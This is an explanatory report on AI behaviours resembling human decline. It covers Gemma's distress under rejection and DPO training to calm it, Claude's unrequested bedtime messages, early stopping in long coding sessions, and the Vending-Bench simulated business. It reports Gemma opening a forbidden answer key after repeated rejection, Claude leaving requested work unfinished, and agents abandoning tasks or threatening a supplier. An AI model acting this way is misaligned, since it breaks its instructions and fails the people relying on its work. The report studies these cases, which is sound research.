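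The difference between the base and post-trained Gemma models is based on few cases. Ten openings with 50 continuations each would give about 30 high-frustration replies for the post-trained model and 10 for the base model. The researchers also selected the openings from replies in which the post-trained model had become frustrated, which could make it look worse in the comparison. The choice of openings doesn't explain Gemma's high scores in the main experiment, where each model wrote its own replies from the beginning.

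These results count against the simplest imitation explanation, in which a model learns distress from human writing and post-training only hides it to some degree. Qwen and OLMo fit that explanation, but Gemma's post-training appears to have increased the distress. All three base models may well have learned from human text how people express distress after repeated failure, but how readily the finished assistant does the same seems to depend on post-training.

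That is compatible with Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects a character from those the base model has learned. Google might have selected an anxious, apologetic one unintentionally. It is also compatible with the objection that post-training can create new habits. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Google's training data, so they could not identify which part was responsible. A comment on *gemma needs help*, their blog post about the study, suggests that training a model too strongly to please users makes it break down when it can't please them, but Soligo and colleagues did not test this.

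The training data responsible might not contain any distressed text. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. They found 6,575 such sets across eight behaviours. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data correctly predicted a resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. These results make it plausible that Gemma's post-training caused its distressed responses by accident, but they don't show that it did.

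Responses to pressure also differ between developers. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared 60 models in nine scenes where a user pushes them. Models from the same developer tended to respond in similar ways, for example by naming the user's feeling or offering an alternative. The comparison doesn't separate post-training from other differences between companies, but it fits the idea that developers can shape how their models respond to pressure.

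### Training Gemma to stay calm

Soligo and colleagues first tried reassuring Gemma. They told it that it was naturally calm when working through problems, and added encouragement to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, the average score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more, a higher rate than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families reached without reassurance.

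The researchers kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, then removed the reassuring text. They paired 280 of these calm replies with frustrated ones to the same puzzles at the same turn. Then they used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model to make one reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. If c and f are the probabilities the model gives to the calm and frustrated replies, and c₀ and f₀ are the original model's probabilities, the quantity to minimise for each pair is:

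loss = ln(1 + e^(−0.1m)), where m = ln(c / c₀) − ln(f / f₀)

At the start, c equals c₀ and f equals f₀, so m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls when the calm reply becomes more likely or the frustrated reply becomes less likely. The constant 0.1 controls how strongly the training responds to changes from the original model.

After one pass through the 280 pairs, the average share of high-frustration replies across the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs came only from number puzzles and the first three turns, but the improvement extended to ordinary questions and eight-turn conversations. Most of the frustrated examples were fairly mild, with only 33 of the 280 scoring 5 or more. One of the calm replies, despite a score of 0, included a statement that the model felt terrible.

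The training did not lower scores on tests of mathematics, science, general reasoning, truthfulness or emotional understanding. In a separate test, another model spent up to 20 turns trying to provoke negative emotion. The trained Gemma expressed about as much of it as Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, but still more than OLMo and OpenAI's open models.

The researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good examples without showing it bad ones. Training on 650 calm replies mixed with 500 general examples did not reduce frustration. Training on a second set, written in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it.

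Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning made the replies longer. On the puzzles with harsh rejections, the average reply grew from 447 words to 836 with the first set and 1,074 with the second, while the DPO model averaged 433. The judge scores each reply by its most negative expression, so a longer reply has more chances to score highly.

Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct maths solutions, rewritten in a calm voice, and 1,500 examples of finding and fixing an error. This reduced the increase in frustration after rejection by 1.78 points. Solutions in a neutral voice, with the same error-fixing examples, reduced it by 1.20 points, so the calm wording was not essential.

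### When the distress is already under way

Soligo and colleagues also tested whether the DPO-trained model could recover. They took replies that scored at least 7, cut them 200 tokens before the end and had Claude rephrase what remained. Each model then continued the rephrased text. The DPO model's continuations still scored at least 5 in 38% of cases, which was better than the original Gemma but about the same as the base model. No model recovered consistently.

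A text predictor should tend to continue a reply that is already full of despair, so this result fits imitation well. But it doesn't show that models get stuck for the rest of a chat. The prefill makes the model continue its current sentence, whereas a new user message gives it a chance to respond differently, as the refrigerator question did.

In a 2026 blog post, *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah ran a related test on Gemma 4, the next version. They replaced the model's first six replies with more frustrated ones, then let the conversation continue. Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply on the following turns, while Gemma 3's stayed about the same. On puzzles, Gemma 4's frustration score stayed above its usual level but below 5. The edit ended before the next reply began, unlike the prefill in the Gemma 3 study, so the results don't show how Gemma 4 would continue a reply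 from the middle of a breakdown.

### Did the answers get worse?

The Gemma study measured how distressed the replies sounded, not whether the answers got worse. The impossible puzzles have no correct answer, so accuracy on them could not fall between the first reply and the eighth. Accuracy on the solvable questions could have shown whether Gemma abandoned right answers under pressure, but the researchers reported only frustration. Some of the breakdowns were clearly useless as answers, but the study does not show whether moderately frustrated replies are worse than calm ones.

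Jhaveri and colleagues list "worse task performance" among the effects found by Soligo's study, but that study did not test it. In their own experiment, Gemma was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors after rejection. However, it broke rules or gave up in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral messages. Almost all of the difference came from Gemma opening an answer key it had been told not to read, which it did more often by 38 percentage points.

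Frustration may have contributed to this. Jhaveri and colleagues measured signals of frustration and desperation inside the network just before each opportunity. An increase of one standard deviation in either signal was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour, after adjustment for the number of rejections. But a rejection is also evidence that the answer is wrong, which gives the model a practical reason to look at the key. Strengthening the signals directly did not produce the same increase, although the researchers made only small changes.

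The user's emotional language could also lower accuracy without making the model frustrated. *TEMPER* (2026) found that rewriting maths problems in emotional language reduced accuracy by about 3% to 5% on average. In many of the failures, the model misread a condition or overlooked a key number. Tests of whether hostile users make a model's work worse therefore need to separate the effect of harder-to-read messages from that of the model's own distress.

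A calmer model can be worse at finding errors. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma towards a joyful character, which lowered its frustration by 2.11 points. But the joyful version caught only 24.5% of the errors planted in solutions, compared with 40.5% for the original. Soligo's DPO model passed its capability tests, but none of them measured whether it could still notice its own mistakes after a rejection.

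### Hidden emotion and newer models

Soligo and colleagues say their behavioural evidence does not settle whether the replies reflect coherent internal states, deliberate role-play or patterns learned from how people express frustration. They consider the replies undesirable whichever is true. Their main worry about training a model to sound calm is that the training might hide an internal state that still affects what the model does. In a more capable model, that would remove a warning sign and make dangerous behaviour harder to predict.

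The researchers tested whether DPO had changed only Gemma's wording by training only some of its 62 layers, the stages through which the network processes text. If it had, training the last layers should have been enough, but training from layer 40 onwards had little effect. Training layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as training all 62.

The researchers also measured how strongly the middle layers favoured words for emotions such as anger and sadness. When they gave the DPO model the text of a distressed conversation, these signals were weaker than in the original Gemma. This suggests that the training changed more than the final choice of words. The result is less informative about hidden emotion, because the measurement depends on emotional words and the researchers acknowledge that they have little besides the text to check it against. Other researchers have found emotion-like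 directions inside Claude that affect its behaviour.

Newer models still show some frustration. Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which Soligo and colleagues cite, describes the model using a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated. Dhoot and Shah mention the bursts of frustration described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They also found that Gemma 4 became more frustrated as rejections accumulated, though much less than Gemma 3, and they don't know what Google changed.

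In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the written reasoning and the visible replies became more frustrated together. In Gemma 4, the replies became more frustrated while the reasoning stayed calm and analytical. This is the opposite of what people worry about with hidden emotion, a calm reply covering a distressed process, and it might mean that Gemma 4's frustration is mostly tone. But the measurements were imprecise, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its reply.

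## Claude telling users to go to sleep

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that it kept telling them to stop working and go to bed. These messages were friendly and came in ordinary sessions, unlike Gemma's distress, which followed repeated rejection. They sound like what friends say at the end of a late conversation, so imitation is an obvious possible cause.

### What users reported

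*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in mid-May that hundreds of people had described this behavior on Reddit over several months. Some messages were a plain "get some rest", and others were more personal. Claude often repeated itself, telling one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". It also often got the time wrong. One user said Claude often told them at about 8:30 a.m. to rest and continue "in the morning".

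PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) reports that the habit began by March and affected models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7. A developer's blog post, *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained*, adds Opus 4.6. In late May, another user complained that Claude had urged them to stop coding one night because "it's late", adding that "your work will be better after some sleep".

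Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, replied on X that this was a "bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, but he did not say what caused it.

It is unclear whether Anthropic succeeded. The company publishes its apps' system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. Neither the June 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5 nor the November prompt for Claude Opus 5 mentions sleep. The November prompt does include instructions to avoid other verbal habits, such as the word "genuinely". The lack of a similar instruction about sleep might mean that training had solved the problem, or that Anthropic had left it alone.

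### How people end a conversation

Turn-taking has no built-in stopping point, because whenever one person finishes, somebody may speak next. In *Opening Up Closings* (1973), Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks used mostly recorded telephone calls to describe how people work together to end a conversation.

People usually start to close a conversation when a topic has run out. One speaker says only "well", "OK" or "so", which Schegloff and Sacks call a possible pre-closing. This gives the other person a chance to bring up anything they have not yet mentioned, in which case the conversation continues. If they just answer "OK", both have agreed to stop. They may then confirm when they will next speak before a final exchange such as "bye" and "bye".

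Speakers can also give a reason for stopping, often presented as being for the other person's benefit, as in "I'll let you go". The reason may come from something said earlier, as when a caller who has learned that a friend was studying offers to let them get back to their books. In another of Schegloff and Sacks's examples, a speaker suggests that the other person lie down and take a nap.

Claude's reported messages contain most of these steps. "It's late" is a reason for stopping, and the remark about better work after sleep presents stopping as good for the user. The proposal to carry on in the morning is an arrangement to talk again. "Now go to sleep" works as the first half of a final exchange, with "good night" as the expected reply.

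The repeated bedtime messages also fit imitation of human conversation, because a person who wanted to leave would try again a little later if the user replied with another coding question. But self-conditioning could produce the same repetition, because one bedtime message in the chat history makes a second more likely. These examples also come from different users, and none of the press accounts covers the whole sequence in a single chat.

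Claude's timing fits the human pattern less well. People normally begin to close a conversation when a topic is finished, but users complained that Claude interrupted their work. Schegloff and Sacks also noted that people who spend long periods together, such as colleagues in an office, can fall silent and start talking again without saying goodbye each time. A chatbot user can also leave and return at any time, so a session is more like sharing an office than talking on the phone, and Claude did not need to close it.

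People aren't very good at timing the end of a conversation either. *Do conversations end when people want them to?* (Adam Mastroianni and colleagues, 2021) covers 932 conversations. In 806 of them, people were surveyed about a recent conversation with someone close to them, and the other 126 were between pairs of strangers in a laboratory. About 2% of the conversations ended when both people wanted, and about 30% ended when at least one did. On average, the length people wanted differed from the actual length by about half the conversation, so a 20-minute talk would be about ten minutes too long or too short.

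Mastroianni and colleagues think this happens because people hide their wish to leave or to stay. Transcripts would therefore show when people stopped talking, but seldom when they wanted to stop. A model trained on them could learn how to word a closing but have little evidence about when to use it. This could contribute to the bad timing, though the study looked only at conversations between people.

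### What each explanation predicts

The press accounts offer four main explanations. Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineering professor, told Fortune that Claude was reflecting what it had read about people's need for sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research lab, suggested that the cause was a hidden instruction in the system prompt or a nearly full context window. Others suspected that Claude was acting on a concern for users' wellbeing, which it could have acquired in training. None of them tested their explanations, but each explanation implies something different about when the messages should appear.

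| Explanation | Time of day | Session length | Topic | History removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing copied from human text | Follows mentions of the hour in the chat, even outdated ones | Matters only because long chats contain more signs of an ending | More likely after a finished task or talk of tiredness | Stops, unless the new message contains such a sign |
| Hidden instruction | Depends on its wording | Sudden increase if software adds it to long chats | Depends on its wording | Continues if the instruction is always present |
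| Trained concern for wellbeing | More likely when the chat suggests it is late | More likely when the user seems to have worked for hours | More likely if the user sounds tired or stressed | Stops, unless the new message suggests tiredness |
| Nearly full context window | No effect | Appears only near the limit | No effect | Stops |

The morning messages show that Claude did not reliably track the time. Claude's apps supply the current date at the start of a conversation, but the model otherwise depends on the transcript. If someone works until midnight and reopens the same chat at 8:30, the last messages may still be about how late it is. A copied closing and sincere-sounding advice to rest would then both come at the wrong time.

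Newswav's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* reports that the messages appeared after long chats, and Glitchwire, a small technology site, lists long coding sessions, extended research and late-night work as settings for them. All four explanations are consistent with this. An ordinary chat is unlikely to fill the context window, since even a hundred exchanges would take up only a small part of it. A long coding session could get much closer to the limit, so a full window might still explain some cases.

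### Was there a hidden instruction?

The Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), does not mention sleep or breaks. It tells Claude to care about the user's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", which a model might over-apply late at night, but it also says Claude should finish a task once it has started.

The same prompt mentions a reminder that Anthropic may add to the end of a user's message in a long conversation to help Claude keep to its instructions, but does not give the reminder's text. If the text encouraged Claude to check on the user, the resulting behavior would look like an effect of conversation length but would come from the software around the model. There may be other unpublished instructions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 where its rules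 for ending a chat came from, and its answer described blocks of instructions that Anthropic leaves out of the published prompt. This evidence is the model's own account, and that version was released after the complaints.

Two things make a hidden instruction less likely. First, the developer's blog post describes a fix that works in Claude Code and over the API, which lets developers build Claude into their own software. This implies that the messages appeared there too, and Anthropic says that its app prompts do not apply to the API. Second, McAllister replied that he planned to fix the problem in future models. Anthropic sometimes revises its prompts without releasing a new model, so it could have removed a troublesome line straight away. His plan therefore suggests that the cause was in the model's training.

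Some users suspected that Anthropic was trying to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers this unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person has been using it. According to Glitchwire, Anthropic had also recently raised its usage limits, which would be odd if it wanted people to log off.

### Human text and training for concern

Claude could have learned the wording from human text, but that doesn't explain why Claude in particular behaved this way or why the complaints began when they did. PCWorld and the developer's blog post mention no Claude model older than the 4.6 versions, and according to the blog post, no other major model does it. This evidence is informal, but if it is accurate, exposure to human conversation cannot be the whole cause, because earlier Claude models and competing chatbots also learned from huge amounts of human text.

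Post-training could help explain why Claude tells users to go to sleep. Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning to teach its models how to respond in sensitive conversations, with rewards based partly on people's preferences and partly on the company's idea of Claude's character. If this training rewarded caring replies to people in distress, Claude might have started giving similar replies to people who were just working late. The June prompt for Fable 5 also includes an instruction never to encourage people to keep talking to Claude. That prompt came out after the complaints, so it can't have caused them, but training towards the same goal might have made Claude more likely to say goodbye.

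ChatGPT had a habit that spread this way. It mentioned goblins unusually often, and according to PCWorld, OpenAI traced this to instructions for a retired "nerdy" personality that had leaked into the training of later models. Few people would attribute the goblins to a pattern in human conversation, and Claude's habit may not come from one either, even though it sounds human.

The two explanations can both be true. A base model learns from people how to end a conversation on the other person's behalf, and post-training then selects a considerate character who does this often. Reports of other kinds of goodbye would make the explanations easier to separate. If Claude is copying human closings, it should sometimes say "enjoy your weekend" or "good luck with the presentation", whereas if it is acting out of concern for wellbeing, it should give advice about rest, food or stress. Nearly all the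 published examples are about rest, which slightly favours concern. But people were specifically collecting examples about rest, so other goodbyes would have attracted less attention.

### Models that can leave a chat

Telling a user to go to bed does not end the conversation. Researchers have also studied what models do when they can actually leave.

In *The LLM Has Left the Chat* (2025), Danielle Ensign, Henry Sleight and Kyle Fish had models continue real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT. The models could leave by calling a tool, writing a phrase, or answering a separate question about whether they wanted to leave. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method.

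The researchers think these figures are too high. The earlier replies often came from a different model, which could raise the rate up to fourfold. The question about leaving also produced false positives in 22% of cases. After correcting for both, they estimated rates of 0.06% to 7% in real use. This range is so wide that it is hard to claim a general tendency to leave. The effect of the earlier replies also fits the other evidence on chat histories, since changing only the assistant's messages can change how a chat ends.

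Anthropic gave some of its models a similar option in 2025. It reports that in tests beforehand, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could, mainly after users persisted with abuse or harmful requests despite repeated refusals. The company intends the feature as a last resort. The sleep messages came up in harmless work sessions, so they probably have a different trigger. The Opus 4 results are therefore poor evidence that Claude wanted to get away from its users.

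In another 2025 study, *Flipping the Dialogue*, most assistants had the opposite fault and tended to keep conversations going when they should have ended. Tarek Naous, Philippe Laban and colleagues trained a model to write the user's side of a conversation, using real WildChat users as examples, and compared it with ordinary assistants instructed to play a user. The trained model was far better at recognising when the dialogue should end.

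This counts against the idea that any model trained on human text will start saying goodbye once a chat gets long. The assistants' training data presumably included plenty of human goodbyes, yet they seldom ended a dialogue at the right point. Post-training had taught them to keep answering. The comparison with Claude is indirect, because these were older models playing the user, but it too suggests that something specific in Claude's training made the bedtime messages common.

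### How strong the case for imitation is

Of the cases so far, this one looks most like a copied human script. The messages closely follow the steps people use to end a conversation, including giving the other person's welfare as the reason. Copying would also explain why the messages came at the wrong time of day. A full context window could explain them only in very long sessions, and their appearance over the API is evidence against a hidden instruction. Most likely, Claude copied a human way of ending conversations and post-training made it too frequent, though trained concern for wellbeing could produce much the same messages with little copying.

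The evidence is anecdotal. Hundreds of complaints are few for a product with millions of users, and they don't show how often the messages appeared per session. People are also more likely to post about a good-night message at 8:30 in the morning than about one at 1 a.m., so the complaints may exaggerate how badly Claude judged the time. The developer's blog post recommends a one-line instruction as a reliable way to stop the messages, but PCWorld found that such requests worked for some users and not for others.

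Also, no one measured whether Claude's work got worse. The user it told to go to sleep for the third time in one night was evidently still getting replies, and those may have been as good as ever. Unwanted reminders to sleep are annoying, but they count as imitated decline only if the answers around them also get worse, for example because Claude leaves a task unfinished.

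## Claude coding sessions that stopped early or lost track

On long coding jobs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, tended to wrap up before finishing when its context window seemed to be running out. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that newer models were stopping too soon, forgetting their own decisions and repeating themselves. Sonnet 4.5's early stopping came from the model itself, while Anthropic traced the decline of Claude Code to three changes in the software around the models, though the two problems could easily look the same to a user.

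### A model that could see its limit

The habit is known as context anxiety. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin.

Sonnet 4.5 was given a running count of the tokens left in its context window. Every request stated the size of the window, normally 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, the API added an update, for example that the session had used 35,000 tokens and had 165,000 left. *Understanding the context window*, an older version of Anthropic's developer guide, said the company had trained Claude to use this count to persist until the very end of a task. It compared a model without the count to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock.

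### What compaction, resets and a newer model show

An engineer at Anthropic dealt with the habit while getting Claude to build whole applications over several hours. Compaction alone did not keep Sonnet 4.5 performing well on long tasks, so the harness, the program that runs the model and supplies its history, used context resets. The resets worked, but they slowed the system, made it more complicated and used more tokens.

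The success of the resets is weak evidence about the cause, because they also fixed a separate problem the engineer describes, in which the model loses coherence as its context window fills.

The failure of compaction is better evidence, because compaction did free up room. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the model a clean slate. The summary presumably still describes a long job already well under way, which might be enough to suggest that it is time to finish.

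But the clue has two weaknesses. Software usually compacts a session only as it nears the limit, which is also when Sonnet 4.5 started to wrap up, so the model could start wrapping up before compaction had any effect. Anthropic advised developers to tell the model beforehand that compaction was coming and that it should not stop early to save tokens. The engineer also judged overall performance on long tasks, so summaries that left out something important may have contributed to the problems.

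With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The habit of stopping early had largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the behaviour "gone" and the resets "dead weight". Opus 4.5 also had a 200,000-token window, so a window of that size doesn't by itself make a model stop early.

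The switch to Opus 4.5 also changed what stayed in the history, because by default the API kept Opus 4.5's earlier reasoning but removed Sonnet 4.5's. The API may also have stopped sending the model a count of its remaining tokens. Anthropic's current guide says that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive this count, but an older page, *What's new in Claude 4.5*, lists Opus 4.5 among the models that track their remaining tokens. If the current guide is right about the period of these tests, Opus 4.5 might have kept going partly because it wasn't told that it was running out of space.

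The evidence consists of observations by Anthropic's engineers. The company published no figures on how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early, how much work it left undone, or how much better resets worked than compaction.

### The countdown and newer models

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that 2026 model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work in very long sessions. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Developers can hide the countdown or add a line saying that plenty of context remains. The guide again gives no figures, but if this advice works, the countdown has an effect separate from the amount of text, since hiding it barely changes the length of the history.

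Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes ends its turn by announcing the next step without doing it, or by asking permission for work the user has already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends a set of instructions to prevent this. One tells the model not to stop because the session is long, but much of the effect comes from the opening sentence, which says that the user isn't watching and can't answer. Some early stopping therefore seems to happen because the model acts as if someone will reply "go ahead", however long the session is.

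Early stopping still occurs in the newest models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists it as something to watch for when Claude Haiku 5.5 works from long agent prompts.

### A human deadline or a habit from training

People running out of time skip details, summarise and promise to do the rest later. Exam answers and meeting minutes contain many examples of this, so a model given a countdown might do the same.

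Training in a limited window could produce the same behaviour without any human example. Suppose a thin but finished program earns a reward of 0.6, a complete one earns 1, and a run that hits the limit earns nothing. If attempting the complete program carries a 50% risk of hitting the limit, the attempt averages 0.5, so training favours the thin version. The habit would become a fault when a developer adds compaction, because the job can then continue past the limit. These rewards are invented, and Anthropic hasn't said how it rewarded Sonnet 4.5. It did say that it trained the model to use the count, though with the opposite aim.

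The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 favours training as the explanation. As with the sleep messages, the two models presumably learned from much the same text, so a human script alone doesn't explain why only one had the habit to a troublesome degree. But both might have learned the script, and post-training might have suppressed it in Opus 4.5.

Igbinedion and colleagues found that models also give up over token limits without a long preceding session. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed between 7 and 4,095 moves, all within the models' output limits. A panel of other models checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. Such statements accompanied 73.4% of failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% by DeepSeek-R1. Sonnet 4.5, the model best known for context anxiety, was one of the least affected, at 10.7%.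 A single puzzle has no long history, so these models were reacting to the text they still had to write.

Attempts with such statements were about 15 percentage points less accurate than the same model's other attempts at puzzles of the same size. When asked afterwards how many tokens they had needed, models overestimated by 24% on these attempts and underestimated by 19% on the rest. Igbinedion and colleagues think overestimating leads models to give up. But they asked for the estimate only after each attempt, so the difficulty could also have caused the overestimate.

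The researchers then trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions that contained no worries about length. On puzzles with seven disks, a size the training didn't include, the rate of these worries fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle in 30. Training can evidently change the habit, but this model probably couldn't have solved most of those puzzles anyway.

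A habit from training seems the more likely main cause of Sonnet 4.5's early stopping, though its way of signing off may have come from human writing. Neither origin would mean that the model had become unable to continue.

### An informal test of caps, padding and earlier turns

In spring 2026, the blogger wonderingaboutai tried to separate some of these pressures in *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?* Anthropic had found emotion-like activity in Sonnet 4.5 when tokens ran low, and the blogger wanted to see whether it also affected the model's work. The test used 250 API calls, with five tasks under seven conditions, six of which are in the table. A hidden cap of 800 tokens did less harm than the cap of 250.

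| Condition | Runs per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 5 | All correct |
| Model told it had about 500 tokens left, with no real limit | 10 | All correct |
| Hidden cap of 250 tokens on the reply | 10 | 56% correct |
| About 150,000 tokens of unrelated text first | 5 | No loss of accuracy |
| 15 earlier turns about coding | 10 | Four tasks always correct, the fifth 10% correct |
| 25 earlier turns about coding | 5 | Four tasks always correct, the fifth never |

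We can learn little about the model from the hidden cap. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't told about the cap, so it wrote replies of normal length, and the API cut off 82% of them. When the model was told about a limit, it wrote shorter plans relative to its code and still got everything right.

The earlier turns harmed one task, which was to write three functions and five test cases from a written description. The amount of text is an unlikely cause, because 150,000 tokens of padding did no harm and fifteen turns of questions and answers would normally be far shorter. In the failures that wonderingaboutai describes, the model wrote its test cases as ordinary text instead of runnable code. The earlier turns were prewritten questions and answers, and Sonnet 4.5 may have continued in their format. It would then have been imitating the history, but not a tired person. wonderingaboutai attributes the failures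 to session fatigue.

This is weak evidence for either conclusion. The effect appeared in one task, on one model, in sets of 10 and 5 runs. A program scored the answers by matching patterns, and Claude Code helped design the test, write the program and score the results. The write-up is also inconsistent. Its 15-turn failure rate comes from 2 failures in 10 runs, but a score of 10% on the fifth task means 9 failures in 10.

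The test also didn't recreate the conditions for context anxiety, because the API updates the token count only after tool calls and the prewritten turns had no tool calls.

### How users and Anthropic first explained the Claude Code decline

By mid-April 2026, many developers were saying that Claude Code had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chip company AMD. The analysis found that the tool had changed between late February and early March. It read fewer files before editing code, made more mistakes, stopped too early more often and asked for unnecessary permission. The analysis linked these changes to less reasoning.

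Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had deliberately weakened the model. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, denied this. He said the company had lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, because users had complained about token use. He also thought the analysis was partly based on a misreading of the data, because Claude Code had stopped displaying the full reasoning.

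The effort setting could not explain every complaint. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set it to the maximum and still found the tool sloppy and repetitive.

On 23 April, Anthropic published a fuller explanation. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said that some changes were meant to benefit users. Some users remained unconvinced, and suspicion about computing power continued. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, but maintained that the decline had specific technical causes.

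### Three changes to the software

Anthropic's account dates each change and names the models it affected.

| Change | Period in 2026 | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less reasoning in sessions of any length |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, then at every turn because of a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
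| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in the final reply | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one test for the two Opus models |

The March bug is the most relevant to long sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so the reasons for each edit are available in later turns. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of the history for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. By the time a session has been idle for an hour, that copy is gone and the service has to process the whole history again. To reduce the cost, engineers decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back.

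The bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, because each request set the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind its current work was lost. Claude kept working with a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them.

The trigger was an idle hour, regardless of the session's length, so even a short session could go wrong after a lunch break. But long projects are more likely to include a break, and they have more reasoning to lose. To someone returning to a large project, the result would have looked like context rot, although the model was reading less text than before. Starting a new session would have helped here as well.

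The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use or tests. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

The three changes may not explain the whole decline, since Laurenzo's analysis places its start in late February, before the first of them. Opus 4.6 had begun setting its own amount of reasoning in early February, which might have contributed, but Anthropic doesn't list that as a cause. The size of the decline is also uncertain. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, far more than the 3% Anthropic found for the word limits alone. Nolan also cites tests by the security company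 Veracode, but they show hardly any decline, since Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%.

### What to check before blaming the model

Before blaming a model for a decline, a user or researcher should check that it still receives the same history, settings and instructions. Anthropic advises developers to capture the exact requests from a few turns and confirm that each repeats the previous one, apart from what is new. Comparing only the messages might not have revealed the March bug, because the deletion of reasoning was triggered by a setting sent along with them. The API also reports how many tokens each request used. In a session without compaction, if the input shrinks from one turn to the next, something has probably removed part of the history.

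Running the same task another way, such as through Anthropic's API, can also help find the cause. The three changes did not affect the API, so a developer who sent it the full history and got good results would have had reason to suspect Claude Code. The Claude Code run would have needed an hour's pause to trigger the March bug.

Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Comparing an older Claude with one of these models inside Claude Code therefore also means comparing two very different sets of instructions.

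## Agents that run a simulated business or repair code for a long time

An agent working alone has nobody to notice that the work is going wrong and start a new session, as a person using Claude Code can. The founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025), which tested how well models keep going by themselves. The models ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. Some runs made a good profit, while others ended with the model abandoning the business or threatening its supplier with legal action.

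### The vending machine

The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order goods by email, set prices and collect the money. It directs a second agent to do physical jobs, such as stocking the machine. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from prices, variety, weather and the day of the week. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the model can also skip to the next morning.

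At each step, the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can save notes outside that window. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. The table shows some of the results.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Average day sales stopped |
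|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 | Still selling at the end, day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Sonnet earned the most on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst one.

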